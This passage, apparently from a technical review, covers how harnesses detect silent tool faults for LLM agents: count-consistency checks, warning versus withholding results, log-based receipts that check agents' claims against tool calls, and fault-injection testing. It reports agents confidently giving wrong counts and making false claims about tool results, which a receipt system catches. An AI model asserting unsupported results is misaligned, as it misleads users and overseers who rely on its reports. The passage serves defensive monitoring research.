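Suppose a catalogue has 150 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. When an agent requests the tumour samples that passed, the harness (the software that runs the agent's tool calls) also queries the API for those that did not pass and for all tumour samples. The counts should be 90, 60 and 150. If the API ignores the quality filter, all three queries return 150, so the first two counts don't add up to the third. The harness repeats the test for each condition, which takes up to six extra queries for a search with three conditions.

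In other exact checks, SilentGuard can change a filter's value to see whether the count changes, or reject a request that uses a parameter missing from the API's published list. Where no exact rule exists, it learns patterns from earlier good results, such as prices being positive. A learned pattern may be wrong, so SilentGuard estimates the pattern's false-alarm rate as 1 ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of good results that fitted it. It treats the pattern as exact only if this rate is 1% or lower, which takes at least 98 good results. No learned pattern met that threshold in the tests, so these checks led only to warnings.

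### Warning the model or withholding the result

When a check fails, the harness repeats the call. If the new result fails too, it can warn the model or withhold the result. Dip and colleagues compared these responses across seven open-weight models on 36 counting tasks. They ran each task with each of six types of silent fault and with no fault. In one version, the prompt also allowed the model to abstain by answering that the count could not be determined.

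| | Wrong count, with a fault | Correct count, with a fault | No count given, with a fault | Correct count, without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No check** | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| **Warning** | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| **Warning and permission to abstain** | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| **Result withheld** | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone changed scores little, although the models' stated confidence fell and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Giving a wrong number but marking it as suspect is more honest than a silent error, but the scoring counts both as wrong.

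Permission to abstain helped only when the model also had evidence. When the model had the same permission but only a general caution that tools might be unreliable, 73.3% of answers were still wrong. With both the warning and the permission, individual models gave wrong answers 0% to 59% of the time. Withholding kept that rate to 4% or less for every model, because the harness accepted only a count that had passed the check. After rejecting two counts, the harness itself answered "cannot be determined".

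Three versions of the more capable GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulty runs without a check. The warning cut one version's rate to 11.3%, but the other two stayed above 50%. It also made all three less likely to accept good data. Their accuracy in runs without faults fell from 92.1% to 71.8%, whereas withholding raised it to 98.1%. Dip and colleagues ran these tests on an internal company platform and cannot release the logs.

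Withholding prevented wrong answers but did not replace them with correct ones. Under faults, the share of correct counts fell by about 14 percentage points, from 16.4% to 2.4%, while the share of wrong ones fell by 72 points. Withholding is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

Agents recovered far more often when the message told them what to do next. In another test, agents queried nine of the real APIs using documentation that had one filter name slightly wrong. When SilentGuard rejected the unknown filter and listed the valid ones, the share of correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Checking filter names against the published list worked as well on its own.

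In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) found something similar with a warning that leaves the suspect result visible and lists other tools the agent could use. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks with injected faults, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. The gain disappeared without the list of tools, while more detail about the fault made no measurable difference. Agents in Dip and colleagues' counting tasks had no such alternative, because the faulty service gave the same wrong count each time.

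### False alarms, blind spots and costs

The exact count check raised no false alarms on fault-free tasks or on 25 queries to live APIs. It can still raise one when records have missing values, because a sample with no quality result belongs to neither group. The learned checks were less reliable. On the multi-step benchmark, SilentGuard's success rate on fault-free tasks was 4.6 points below that of Panthi and Abdelfattah's method.

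SilentGuard also cannot detect a fault that keeps the arithmetic consistent. When Dip and colleagues ran the harness without a model on six new fault types, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining errors were in cases the check could not detect. A version that tried to repair the counts returned more correct answers but also labelled 49 wrong ones as verified.

In runs with a fault, SilentGuard raised the average time from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds and token use from 3,183 to 9,055. The extra tokens came from the additional turns the agent took after a rejection, because the replies to the check queries never entered the agent's context.

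The check needed an average of 5.2 extra queries per search, so a script with 100 searches would need about 520 extra queries. Checking one search might be enough to catch a misnamed filter, because a loop sends the same filter name every time, but it would miss a typo in a value used only in another search.

### Sending a warning through a script

The agents in these tests read every tool result, but the catalogue returned only a number, so they had as little information as a model that reads a one-line printout. The harness sends the extra queries itself, so they should work equally well when a script makes the original request, but getting their outcome to the model is harder.

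Under programmatic calling, a warning attached to a result goes to the script, not the model. If the host application adds the warning as a new field, the script will probably ignore it. If it adds a sentence after the data, Python's JSON parser raises an exception, but the error message doesn't include that sentence. The model would get the error but not the advice on which tools to try instead.

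Withholding data would also leave the result dependent on the model's code, which SilentGuard was designed to avoid. If the host application replaces North's data with an error, the repaired script lists North as not counted, but a script that catches and ignores exceptions still turns the error into zero. SilentGuard's final safeguard, which accepts only a number that passed a check, is also unsuitable here because a total calculated by a script may not match any single tool result.

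The host application could instead keep a list of failed checks and hold back the final answer. It would send the model the list and ask for a revision, which would add a model turn only when a check had failed. There appears to be no published test of this with scripts.

### Using the host application's records

The host application has a copy of every result it supplies, including the timeout message that a script discarded. Anthropic recommends logging all calls and results. Each request has a label that ties it to its script, so a developer can group North's query with the other four. Ordinary code can then search the log for error text, empty lists or replies of exactly 100 rows, without using any model tokens.

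Sethi's status line has the model declare whether a lookup worked, which the model can judge only from evidence in the printout. A check against the log would find North's timeout even if the script printed only "West". But the check has to look for signs of failure, because recalculating the total, as Kaynar's monitor did, would not detect missing rows.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents a system that compares an agent's claims with such a log. For each call, the software that runs the tools writes a signed receipt that the model cannot forge, recording the number of results and key facts. In a test with 1,800 prepared responses, the system caught 91% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound responses. It added less than 15 milliseconds per response.

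Whether a 4% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how often agents make false claims. If 5% of responses contain one, just over half of the alarms are genuine. If only 1% do, about 19% of the alarms are genuine. Basu worked alone and inserted the errors artificially, so the rates may differ in real use.

The method would carry over only in part. It could catch an invented call, or a claim that a search found nothing when the log contains results. But the model is also supposed to cite the receipt behind each claim, and it would not have the receipts unless the script printed them. West's total of $120,000 would not appear in any receipt because the script calculated it. Basu also acknowledges that a receipt remains valid when the tool's data is wrong.

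According to the *Code Mode* documentation for Docker's agent software, the terminal shows each call inside a script as it happens, with its result or error, but hides the script's own output. The call entries are only for live display, and the software doesn't add them to the model's conversation or the saved session history. A person watching could therefore see North's timeout while the model receives only West's total, and someone who opens the saved session the next day would find no separate record of the failed call. Developers can keep a record by storing the events that Docker's software sends to connected programs.

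In Docker's design, the model receives the list of calls, with their results or errors, if the script throws an exception or returns something unexpected. A script that catches the exception without reporting it loses this information, so a crash can be more useful to the model than a run that finishes without an error.

Searching the log with code preserves the savings of programmatic calling. Having a second model read all the logged results would lose most of those savings, so a developer might do it only for high-stakes answers or answers the code has flagged.

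### Testing a repair against the same fault

A developer can test a fix by causing the same fault before and after adding it. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) provides software that records a normal run, replays it with one tool result changed, and then repeats the faulty run with the fix in place. The software's library has ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types.

One of the 12 types is the silent empty result, where a tool returns nothing and reports no error. The agent passes if it treats the answer as unknown instead of concluding that nothing exists. Five agents averaged 4.2 passes out of 10, the lowest average of any type, with individual scores ranging from 1 to 9.

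Mazumder and Lia tested several fixes on the weakest agent, using ten scenarios for each type of failure. Retrying failed calls raised the number of timeout scenarios it passed from 3 to 10. On silent empty results, retrying raised passes from 1 to 2, and checking the structure of the result gave 4. Combining both with a filter for hidden instructions gave 7, but the same combination gave only 6 on timeouts, so adding more fixes can undo part of a gain. On outdated data, the agent passed 3 or 4 scenarios whatever they added. With so few scenarios, a difference of one or two passes may be chance.

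AgentCheck's agents read each result directly, and the software would need an extension to run a model's scripts. The method suits scripts because it changes a result before the recipient receives it. A developer could return an empty list for North to two agents, one that calls the database directly and one that writes a script, and then compare the printout and the final answer. The two runs would also provide the matched comparison that the fault experiments lack.
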